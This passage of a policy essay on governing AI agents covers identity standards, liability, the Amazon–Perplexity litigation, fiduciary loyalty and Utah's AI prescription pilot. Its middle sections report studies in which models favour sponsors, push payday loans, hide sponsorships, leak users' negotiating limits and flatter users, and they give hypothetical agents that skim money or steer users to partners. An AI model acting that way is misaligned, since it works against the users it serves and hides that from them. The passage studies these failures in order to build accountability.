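China has gone furthest in turning these ideas into a national system. Its standards on connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, include rules for identity codes and their associated credentials. In *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"* (2026), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology explains that a registration provider verifies an agent before opening an account for it, assigning it a unique code and issuing credentials, which the provider can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they work together.

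More than 2,000 agents in key industries had received codes by the end of a launch meeting in Beijing on 21 July, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026). A single firm with 2,000 patients could need about that many if each patient's agent must have its own code. The standards are guidance, so companies don't have to follow them. The hospital could use a code to identify the agent it was dealing with, but it would need a separate credential to learn whether the patient had authorised the settlement.

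The United States is at an earlier stage. Mohanty notes that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has started an initiative on agent standards. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposing a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. Mohanty wants more standardisation of identification and attribution, especially where several agents work together.

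### Three agents at a bank

Mohanty's example of a retail bank shows why attribution is harder when several agents are involved. An onboarding agent checks the identity of new customers, a credit agent decides whether to lend to them, and a transaction agent pays out the money. A foreign attacker exploits a weakness in the onboarding agent's workflow to open accounts for people who don't exist. The credit agent relies on the identity check and approves loans, and the transaction agent relies on that approval and sends the money. The attacker moves the money abroad before any employee notices, and also steals customers' identity data.

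Suppose 200 false accounts each borrow $5,000, for a total of $1 million. Investigators would start with the transfers and work backwards.

| Record | What it would probably show | Does it locate the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and signatures of the three agents | All three belonged to the bank | No, but it rules out an impostor |
| Permissions | Each agent stayed within its authority | No |
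| Transaction agent's log | It paid approved loans to the listed accounts | No, but it shows where the money went |
| Credit agent's log | It accepted the mark "identity verified" without checking further | No, but it shows how the error spread |
| Onboarding agent's log | It marked customers as verified although a required check was missing | Yes |

The onboarding log helps only if it contains the evidence behind each decision. A log that contains only "identity verified" 200 times looks the same as one for 200 honest customers. The bank needs to record which documents the agent received, which checks it ran and what each check returned. It also needs to put the same reference number on the identity check, the loan and the transfer, so that investigators can follow one account through all three logs.

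Finding the failure afterwards doesn't recover the $1 million, but the same records could help prevent such losses if the credit agent's software required them before approving a loan and refused any customer whose file lacked a completed check. Chan and colleagues also propose real-time monitoring alongside logs, which in this case might detect that 200 new customers had supplied the same phone number.

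Even a perfect record wouldn't settle who should bear the loss. The weakness could be in software the bank bought, in the way the bank connected it to the credit agent, or both. The bank's contract with its supplier might also limit what the supplier has to pay.

### Developers against deployers

Model developers who want responsibility to lie with deployers told Mohanty that they have little visibility into how customers use their models, and that their contracts often forbid them to look. Deployers responded that developers design the guardrails and also hold more power in the relationship, because they determine how customers can use the agents. Mohanty adds that users may also be liable, since some will use agents to cause harm.

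Both sides have a point. If the patient's agent pays the hospital $1,800 instead of $1,400, the model may have misread the settlement letter, or the deployer may have set the payment cap at $1,800 and never lowered it. It seems fairest for each company to answer for what it controlled, since the developer couldn't have known about the cap and the deployer couldn't have retrained the model. The argument about visibility is weaker, though, because the two companies wrote the contract that prevents the developer from seeing the log. They could agree that the deployer will hand over the relevant part after an incident.

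One researcher told Mohanty that "the last person holding the bag" shouldn't automatically be responsible. The Reserve Bank of India appears to disagree in a report on AI, which suggests that regulated institutions should remain liable for any loss their customers suffer. But the two positions are compatible if the question of who compensates the customer is separate from who bears the final cost. A bank could repay its customers first and then recover the money from the supplier whose software failed.

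The firm that helps with medical bills could voluntarily make the same promise, to refund within 30 days any payment its agent made by mistake and to take up the matter with the developer rather than leaving that to the patient. This would help the patient much more than a log would, because few people would sue an AI company over $400, even with excellent evidence.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The most prominent lawsuit over an agent that didn't identify itself has so far been about permission. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block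 the agent.

Amazon relied on the main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to temporarily keep the agent off Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge found Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, even if customers had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and overturned it on 4 August.

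The appeals ruling depended on how the browser works. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the customer's own browser contacts Amazon. The hacking law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool.

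The judges also wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. They left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service and did not decide whether a different technical design would change the result. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, quotes them as saying there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. The ruling therefore doesn't determine who pays when an agent orders the wrong product.

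Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. On 1 December, a judge in California cut parts of the new complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. No court has yet given a final judgment.

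Amazon already knew the agent was Perplexity's, so better identification wouldn't have ended their dispute. The companies disagree about whether an agent needs the website's permission as well as the customer's. Perplexity also had a commercial reason not to identify its agent, since Amazon could have used the information to block it.

In September Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, saying that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. According to the message shown to Muse's users, access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). That wording suggests that the customer may be the one breaking the contract. A patient could be in the same position if a hospital's website bans agents, so the agent's developer should warn the patient before the agent logs in.

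### Surveillance, anonymity and small developers

A complete record of what an agent does for a patient would include the patient's illnesses, debts and arguments with the insurer. In November 2026, two users of Perplexity's Comet browser sued the company, alleging that the browser kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they had turned this off. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that both had used it to research medical conditions. The claims are unproven, but they show why patients might not want a company to keep a detailed log, even one meant to protect them.

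Companies can reduce this risk without giving up attribution. The firm could keep the log encrypted, delete it a year after the case closes, and give the hospital only the entries about a disputed action. It could also store hashes of sensitive documents and leave the originals with the patient, who could produce them in a dispute. The software has to add a random number to short entries before hashing them, because otherwise anyone could work out a hashed payment by trying every amount up to $1,800.

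An agent's action can be traced to its user without everyone knowing the user's name. A patient who asks three hospitals for the price of a scan could have the agent show each one a different ID number, so that the hospitals can't link the requests. The firm that provides the agent would know who was behind each number and would reveal it only under stated conditions, such as a court order. Chan and colleagues argue that law enforcers need some way to identify people who use agents to do harm. This arrangement would give them one, though the patient has to trust the firm to protect the list.

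Harm to small developers is harder to avoid. Registration that costs a large company almost nothing could be too expensive for a two-person startup, and somebody who runs an open-source agent at home may have no company to vouch for it. Whoever can revoke an agent's credentials to stop fraud can also revoke them to shut out a competitor. Websites could also shut out competitors by accepting signatures only from a few well-known companies. Perplexity has accused Amazon of wanting to keep agents out because they don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

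An open system would let anyone publish a key without permission, so a fraudster could create a new one every day and the hospital would gain nothing by blocking the old ones. An identity deters misuse only if losing it would hurt its owner. I would match the requirement to the action. Any valid key should be enough to ask for the price of a scan, but an agent that signs a payment plan should have a verified person or company behind it.

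### What a company could promise

A company could make a promise precise enough to test, such as "Our agent signs every request it makes to a website and puts a case number on every email. Anyone with a complaint can use that number to reach a responsible person at our company within five working days. We keep a linked record of every tool call until one year after the task ends, and the user can have a copy." A promise like "All our agents are fully accountable" is too vague to test. The company should also state who pays for mistakes, because the promise above doesn't cover that.

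A company can keep most of this promise with existing technology. Signatures, case numbers and linked logs need only ordinary software. Delegated credentials are harder because they work only if the hospital's systems can read them. For some time, many billing offices will still have to call the firm or look up a case number. No company can promise a complete record of what other companies' agents do with the tasks it passes on.

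Outsiders can partly check whether a company keeps these commitments. A consumer group could send the agent to a website the group runs and inspect the agent's signature, then file a complaint and time the response. It could also request its copy of the log and compare it with its own inbox and bank statement. An email or payment missing from the log would prove that the log was incomplete, but a log that matched perfectly could still omit steps that left no trace in either place. To find those steps, an auditor would need to compare the firm's log with the records of the model's developer and of each tool the agent used.

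## What would it mean for an agent to act in its user's best interests?

Even a complete log of an agent's actions may not show whose interests it served. Suppose the patient settles with the hospital for $1,400 and needs time to pay. The agent arranges a loan, even though the hospital offers a cheaper instalment plan. The log would record the loan, but the patient would also want to know whether the lender paid the firm that runs the agent. Mohanty covers this in the last of his nine areas, value alignment, where he asks for mechanisms that make agents act in their users' best interests.

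Researchers usually mean something wider by value alignment. Riedl and Desai describe it as making an AI system behave consistently with human values, and they note that developers have largely settled on the criteria of being helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness protects everyone, including people who never chose the agent. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) draws on a model with four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. An agent that lied to win the patient a refund might satisfy Mohanty's definition but would fail the wider one.

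### Instructions, preferences, interests and other people

Suppose the insurer pays for a back scan only after six weeks of pain. The patient had been in pain for three weeks, and tells the agent to write "six". What the agent should do depends on the standard it has to meet:

- Following instructions: it writes "six".
- Serving preferences: the patient wants the insurer to pay and would probably be happy with an honest way of getting there, so the agent looks for another ground in the policy, such as a doctor's urgent referral.
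- Serving interests: a false claim could cost the patient their insurance or lead to a fraud charge, so the agent warns them and doesn't send it.
- Respecting third parties: the insurer is entitled to the truth, and its other customers pay for false claims through their premiums, so the agent doesn't send it even if nobody would ever find out.

Telling the lie might well be in the patient's interests if it were certain to go undetected. A promise to serve the user's best interests therefore doesn't reliably protect anyone else. Under the law of agency, however, a client can't authorise an agent to break the law. Riedl and Desai propose training AI agents to be loyal to their users except where that would mean breaking the law.

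A user's preferences and interests can also conflict when everything is legal. An exhausted patient might tell the agent to pay the full $1,800, even though one more letter would probably save them $400. The agent should mention the $400 and then do as the patient says. A company that promised to put users' interests above their instructions would be promising to overrule them based on what its agent had found in their email.

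### Loyalty in the law of agency

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article with the same title as Mohanty's paper, explains what American law expects of a human agent. The agent has to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. (The principal is the person the agent represents, here the patient.) The law prohibits four kinds of conduct in particular, which a human agent handling the bill might commit as follows:

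| The agent may not | Example |
|---|---|
| Profit from the principal's transactions | Take a referral fee from the lender |
| Support the other side | Tell the hospital how much the patient could afford |
| Compete with the principal or help a competitor | Steer the last grant from a hardship fund to another client |
| Use the principal's property or confidential information for other purposes | Sell the patient's diagnosis to an advertiser |

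The principal can agree to some of these things, but only if the agent has disclosed the relevant facts. An agent can also be disloyal without leaving the principal any worse off than they expected. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a buyer sends an agent to purchase 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, charges the buyer $10,000 and keeps the $1,000 difference, even though it belongs to the buyer.

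An agent can make a bad purchase without being disloyal. Riedl and Desai also mention an AI agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs by mistake, not to secretly benefit someone else. The distinction matters for commitments because better models should reduce mistakes but won't remove a company's reasons to favour a partner.

Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and Kolt doesn't think these agents show their users the single-minded loyalty that the law expects of human agents. He discusses several ways to bring them closer to that standard, such as requiring agents to tell users about possible conflicts of interest and to keep users' information confidential. Regulators could also presume that an agent is disloyal until someone explains how its actions served the user. For the loan, the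 firm would need a record of the alternatives the agent considered and why it rejected the hospital's plan.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn against applying these rules directly to software because it doesn't respond to incentives and penalties as a person does. They use agency law to specify which harms to avoid, and look for ways to build the protections into the software.

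### Why helpfulness is not enough

Training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless doesn't settle what it should do when the company and the user want different things. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks for an item at less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, but buys the $450 one because its company has a deal with the seller. The agent has been helpful, since the user has the item within budget, and it has said nothing false and caused no apparent harm. But the user has paid $25 more than necessary and may never know about the lower price.

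The same thing can happen without a commission. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent that pays more for a record player because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values in the model's training. The user might share those values but didn't ask the agent to spend money on them.

A deployer can easily introduce a bias through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a user normally doesn't see. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, which described how its models should behave, ranked instructions from the platform and the developer above those from the user. This order is sensible because otherwise a user could cancel a safety rule by asking, but it also lets an instruction to favour certain sellers outrank the user's wish for the best price. That's acceptable in a shop's own assistant, because customers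 know the shop wants to sell them things, but it's a problem in an agent that a company presents as working for the user.

### Who owes the duty?

An AI agent can't accept a legal duty or pay for breaching one, so any duty of loyalty has to fall on a company. Lange argues that it falls on the developer, meaning whoever controls how the system treats its users. That company can change the system's behaviour, memory and objectives at any time, and users can't see how it decides on these changes or protect themselves against them.

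Control alone isn't enough, since employers have power over their employees' welfare without owing them this kind of loyalty. Lange thinks the difference is an undertaking. One side promises, in words or through its conduct, to look after the other side, which then has good reason to count on the promise. He argues that a company can make such an undertaking by designing an assistant that appears to be on the user's side. His account covers assistants that people use over weeks or months, so it fits a six-week billing dispute much better than a single price comparison.

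Companies that share control of an agent also share the duties. The firm that helps with medical bills would be accountable for taking the lender's commission, and the developer would be accountable for training the model to keep people chatting. Lange leaves open who would be responsible for a model that users run on their own computers.

On this account, a conflict of interest is a breach of loyalty even if it harms no one. Lange compares it to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture she personally profits from. She has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiaries couldn't rely on her judgment. A company has to eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it has to neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect decisions, and if that fails, it has to stop the activity. The billing firm could eliminate its conflict by refusing commissions, try to neutralise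 it by keeping information about commissions away from the model and the staff who design its recommendations, or stop recommending loans.

This is a demanding standard, although Lange accepts that companies may make a profit. He is describing how companies should organise themselves, not what courts currently enforce. But if a legal duty can arise from an undertaking, a public promise to act in users' best interests might help to create one. Lange notes that the law often upholds such undertakings even when the contract disclaims them. A legal duty would be good for users, but the possibility gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the phrase "best interests" out of its voluntary commitments.

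### The debate over information fiduciaries

Lange's proposal builds on an older argument about online companies. In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries". People have to trust these companies with sensitive information and can't easily check what happens to it, as with a doctor or lawyer. Balkin concluded that the companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. They could still make money from users' data, but not by using it against them.

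In the best-known criticism, published in 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a company can't be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders, especially if it earns money by holding people's attention and selling advertisements. They also doubted that anyone could enforce such broad duties across millions of users. They worried that the reassuring label would displace stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting their business models.

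Balkin replied that directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. He also thought lawmakers could adopt his proposal alongside stronger competition rules. Lange responds to the criticism by applying the proposal only to long-running relationships with AI assistants and asking for specific internal measures, such as separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design how the assistant treats users. He too presents it as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

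Balkin's reply about shareholders is convincing for a legal duty but much weaker for a voluntary one. If no law requires loyalty, directors can abandon the promise when it becomes expensive. Mohanty lists two related open questions: the gap between public-interest values and the profit motive, and whether regulation could force companies to close it. A voluntary promise is therefore more credible if it removes the temptation, for instance by banning commissions, than if it relies on the company to resist.

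### How a commission changes a recommendation

The loan shows how small a bias can do damage. Suppose the hospital's instalment plan is worth $100 to the patient, after counting its cost and convenience, and the loan is worth $92. The hospital pays the firm nothing for a referral, while the lender pays $20. Let *w* be the weight the agent gives to a dollar of commission compared with a dollar of benefit to the patient. The scores are then:

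- hospital plan: 100 + 0*w* = 100
- loan: 92 + 20*w*

The loan scores higher when 20*w* is more than 8, so the agent recommends the worse option whenever *w* is above 0.4. At a weight of 0.5, the loan scores 102. The patient loses $8 and the firm gains $20. Across 10,000 patients, the patients lose $80,000 and the firm gains $200,000.

In general, the weight needed to change the recommendation is the difference in value to the user divided by the difference in commission. If the loan were worth $98, a weight just above 0.1 would be enough. Commissions therefore influence the recommendation most when the options are close in value to the user, which is also when the user is least likely to notice.

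The firm could produce the same effect without anyone choosing a value for *w*, by instructing the agent to "mention our partners where suitable" or by training the model on conversations that led to sales. Disclosing the commission doesn't change the weight, but it lets the patient discount the advice. Paying the $20 to the patient would solve the problem, because the loan would then be worth $112 to them and the agent would be right to recommend it.

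### Do models favour sponsors?

AI companies have started to sell advertising, so these conflicts are now real. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models handle a conflict of interest. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant, with instructions that encouraged but didn't require it to favour certain airlines. It had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, models recommended it 64.1% of the time to users who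 seemed well off and 48.6% to those who seemed poor.

When users asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten. Models rarely lied about the flights but often omitted information. Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the least likely to recommend the sponsored flight, failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where Wu and colleagues measured this. A company could therefore do well on a promise not to favor sponsors and badly on a promise to disclose them.

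These results show how models behave when a deployer nudges them, rather than by default. A model can serve the user in one product and the sponsors in another, depending on a sentence in the system prompt. The tests also used simulated users, and developers have since released newer models. But Maier and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and one released in April 2026 did so 73% of the time.

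In the most worrying test, the user was in financial trouble and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted them in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The test searched for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted warnings against them, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare. Both OpenAI models are old, but Wu and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.1 recommended a harmful loan 71% of the time.

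Maier and colleagues also found that users could defend against the expensive flights by first asking for a neutral table comparing the options. This cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. A patient whose agent arranges a loan without consulting them cannot ask for a table. The company should therefore have the agent produce one before any purchase, although it will help less when every option is harmful.

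### Loyalty in a negotiation

An agent can also be disloyal by helping the other side. A model trained to assist whoever is talking to it may be too helpful to the hospital's clerk. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected this problem, even though companies already sell agents that phone restaurants and make appointments for their users.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, turned five duties from agency law (loyalty, staying within authority, confidentiality, honesty and diligence) into automatic checks. Seventeen open-weight models negotiated for simulated users in 18 kinds of dispute or sale, including hospital bills and insurance claims. In 48% of the agreements they reached, the model breached at least one duty. Individual models completed between 6% and 75% of their negotiations correctly, without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

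Models often revealed the worst terms their user would accept, and the worst model did so in 80% of negotiations. To measure how much this hurt the user, Liu used a simple rule-based program. It normally captured 70% of the available gain for its user, but adding one sentence that revealed the user's limit reduced this to zero.

Losing the whole gain is close to a worst case, because Liu programmed the other side to exploit every disclosure, which Liu notes AI negotiators often fail to do. The models also ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, which may have hurt their performance. Still, results varied widely, so customers have reason to ask for figures on the agent they're using, especially as they may not be able to judge it for themselves. Liu cites a trial in which Anthropic's employees had agents trade for them. The quality of the model affected the prices, but the employees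 didn't notice the difference.

Training can help an agent act in its user's interests. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines loyalty as controlling information, so that the agent doesn't leak anything the other side can exploit or accept manipulative claims from it. Small models trained against an AI opponent leaked information 31 to 44 percentage points less often in single exchanges. That's a large improvement, but a dispute over a bill takes many exchanges, and one leak may be enough to weaken the user's position.

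### Flattery

An agent can fail its user by agreeing too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. If the patient is sure that a valid charge is wrong, a flattering agent might praise their case and spend six weeks contesting it while late fees accumulate. Lange traces sycophancy to a training method in which people rate a model's answers, because raters tend to reward agreement. This can happen even if the developer has no financial reason to encourage it, but a developer that earns more when people keep using its product also has a reason not to fix it.

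It isn't clear how much flattery changes what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared human and AI advisers on decisions with real consequences about how generous to be. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed their behaviour. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay on AI advertising, cites a 2023 analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI was as good as humans at changing people's attitudes and behaviour. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since flattery mostly encourages people to do what they already intended. Flattery could still harm a patient who was about to start a hopeless dispute, particularly if the agent pursues the dispute for them.

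### Turning "best interests" into promises

"Our agent acts in your best interests" fails the test of precision, because the company can always argue that a loan had some advantage. It would do better to promise several narrower things:

| Promise | Can a company keep it today? | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|
| We take no money from anyone the agent recommends, or we pass all of it on to you | Yes | An auditor with access to the accounts |
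| Before any purchase, you see the options compared, their prices and any commission | Yes, if ordinary software supplies the prices and commissions | Anyone with an account, except for commissions the company hides |
| Sponsorship doesn't affect recommendations | Not with certainty, but the company can publish test results | An auditor who can switch the sponsorship off |
| The agent never reveals your limit to the other side | Partly: software can block the figure but not every hint | A consumer group posing as the hospital |
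| The agent makes no false statements for you | Not with certainty | Testers posing as dishonest users |
| We don't use what the agent learns about you for advertising | Yes | An auditor with access to the company's data systems |

The last promise addresses one of Mohanty's examples, in which an agent that knows its user intimately serves emotionally manipulative ads without revealing what information it used. The ban on false statements protects the insurer and the hospital, who are not covered by a duty to act in the user's best interests. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers have further duties.

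To test whether sponsorship affects recommendations, an auditor could give the agent 1,000 requests twice, once with the sponsorship arrangements in place and once without. Some recommendations would change anyway because models' outputs vary from run to run, but without bias, about as many should move towards sponsors as away from them. If 60 recommendations changed and 50 of those moved towards a sponsor, the probability of getting a split at least that favourable to sponsors by chance would be less than one in a million. An auditor could test for flattery in the same way, by giving the agent identical bills from a neutral patient and from one who is certain of being right, and checking whether its advice changes.

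The company should publish the test's code along with the result. When Maier and colleagues first tried to repeat the flight experiment from its written description, they measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, far below the roughly 65% they expected from the original results. The rate was low because the AI model that graded the answers had run out of space and returned blanks. A company that made the same mistake could publish a reassuring figure without knowing it was wrong.

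A ban on commissions also needs to cover shared ownership. If the billing firm and the lender belonged to the same parent company, the firm could steer patients towards the loan without receiving a commission. Any company that shares an owner with the firm should therefore count as a sponsor under the promise, and the table of options should label it as one.

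## What do duties in healthcare, law and finance require when an agent does the work?

During the six-week dispute, the patient's agent might advise that a follow-up scan can wait, that accepting $1,400 would end the right to contest the bill, and that selling some shares would cost less than a loan. A doctor, lawyer or financial adviser who gave this advice would owe the patient legal duties, but the company behind the agent may owe none.

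Fiduciary duties differ across healthcare, law and finance, though Mohanty calls all three "fiduciary contexts". Lawyers in common-law countries are fiduciaries to their clients. Doctors owe their patients a duty of care everywhere, but courts disagree on whether they are also fiduciaries. In cases about patients who wanted to see their own records, Canada's Supreme Court decided in 1992 that doctors are, and Australia's High Court declined to follow it in 1996. In American finance, whether a firm is a fiduciary depends on its licence. A company that promised to meet "professional duties" would have to say which profession and country it meant.

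### Healthcare: care, consent and confidentiality

A doctor has to treat patients with reasonable skill, explain the important risks before they agree to treatment, and keep their information confidential. Patients can sue a doctor who fails in these duties, and a licensing board can revoke the doctor's license. AI has mostly done supporting work in clinics so far. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, lists taking notes during visits, looking up evidence, and drafting paperwork. The doctor still has to check the note and choose the treatment.

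Other rules partly fill the gap HIPAA leaves when patients pick their own agent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires many health apps to notify users if the app discloses their health data without permission. In 2023 it enforced this rule against GoodRx, a drug-discount service that had shared such data with advertisers. Washington State requires consent before a company collects health data it doesn't need for the service. But patients in most states have no general right to the same confidentiality from an agent's company that a clinic would owe them, so a company could usefully promise it.

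States have also started to regulate AI that poses as a clinician. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed professional is providing the care. This rule governs how a product presents itself, so an agent could comply and still give dangerous advice about a drug. Illinois had already gone further in August 2025, when it banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions.

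### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah has let an AI system do something that normally takes a licence. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which an agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the process:

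1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The agent asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent lab tests.
4. The agent applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor.
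5. The pharmacist sees that an AI system issued the renewal and can also refer it to a doctor.

The agent can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients must first acknowledge a notice that they are dealing with AI, and they can ask for a doctor at any point. Doctronic may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even with names removed. The original list of 192 drugs still included some with serious risks, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

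In return, Utah agreed not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for these renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as that clinician had no direct contact with the patient. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

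Doctors check fewer of the agent's decisions as the pilot proceeds. Nolla Health, which began a similar pilot for acne creams and gels in October, follows the same pattern, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports:

| Doctor's review | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
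| Afterwards, for every patient | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Afterwards, for a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in an April letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider whether the drug still works and the dose is right. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other problems. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address what happens when doctors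 stop approving each renewal.

The board also complained that nobody had consulted it before the launch. Nolla met with the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

### What the first results show

Doctronic was still in the first phase in August. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

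- The agent recommended renewal in 720 cases. The first doctor agreed in 655 of them and wanted more information in the other 65.
- After a second doctor looked at those 65, about 22 remained in which neither doctor had found the renewal appropriate.
- The agent referred the other 280 cases to a doctor. The doctors agreed with 193 of these referrals and considered 87 overly cautious.

These results are encouraging. The State of Utah reported that doctors agreed with the agent as often as with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. But outside testers had found weaknesses that an attacker might exploit.

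But agreement between doctors and the agent is weak evidence of safety. The doctors who reviewed the cases worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. These doctors also judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about dizziness, the doctor wouldn't know the patient was dizzy, and both could approve the wrong drug. A patient's full medical record would help catch such cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to it, and the state later listed better access to records among its improvements to the pilot.

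The first phase also includes only 250 patients. Even if none suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Sampling in the last phase would miss most rare errors. If 10 of 10,000 renewals in a month were dangerous, a sample of 5–10% would contain, on average, at most one of them, and the patient might have taken the pills before anyone reviewed it.

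Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found some referrals overly cautious. That may help patients who need their medication. But Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, so it has a financial reason to approve more of them. The early results also describe the more cautious version of the system. A company in this position should promise to return to full review whenever it changes its agent to approve more requests.

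The state postponed most measurements of patient benefit until later phases, so the benefit is also unknown. Utah has nevertheless expanded the programme. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other pilots announced alongside Nolla's, one for refills and one in which AI drafts exercise plans for pelvic-floor therapy. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal-medicine doctors and students, had urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

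### Law: a lawyer can delegate the draft but not the judgement

An American lawyer owes clients competence, confidentiality, communication and loyalty, and owes the court candour. The American Bar Association (ABA) explained how these duties apply to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own rules, and it predates most of today's agents. Applied to a lawyer who uses an agent to contest the hospital bill, it would require the following:

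- **Competence:** The lawyer has to understand the tool's limits and check its work as closely as the task requires.
- **Confidentiality:** If the tool learns from what users enter, the client must give informed consent before the lawyer enters confidential details. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.
- **Supervision:** Managers at the firm need clear policies on AI and have to train staff to follow them.
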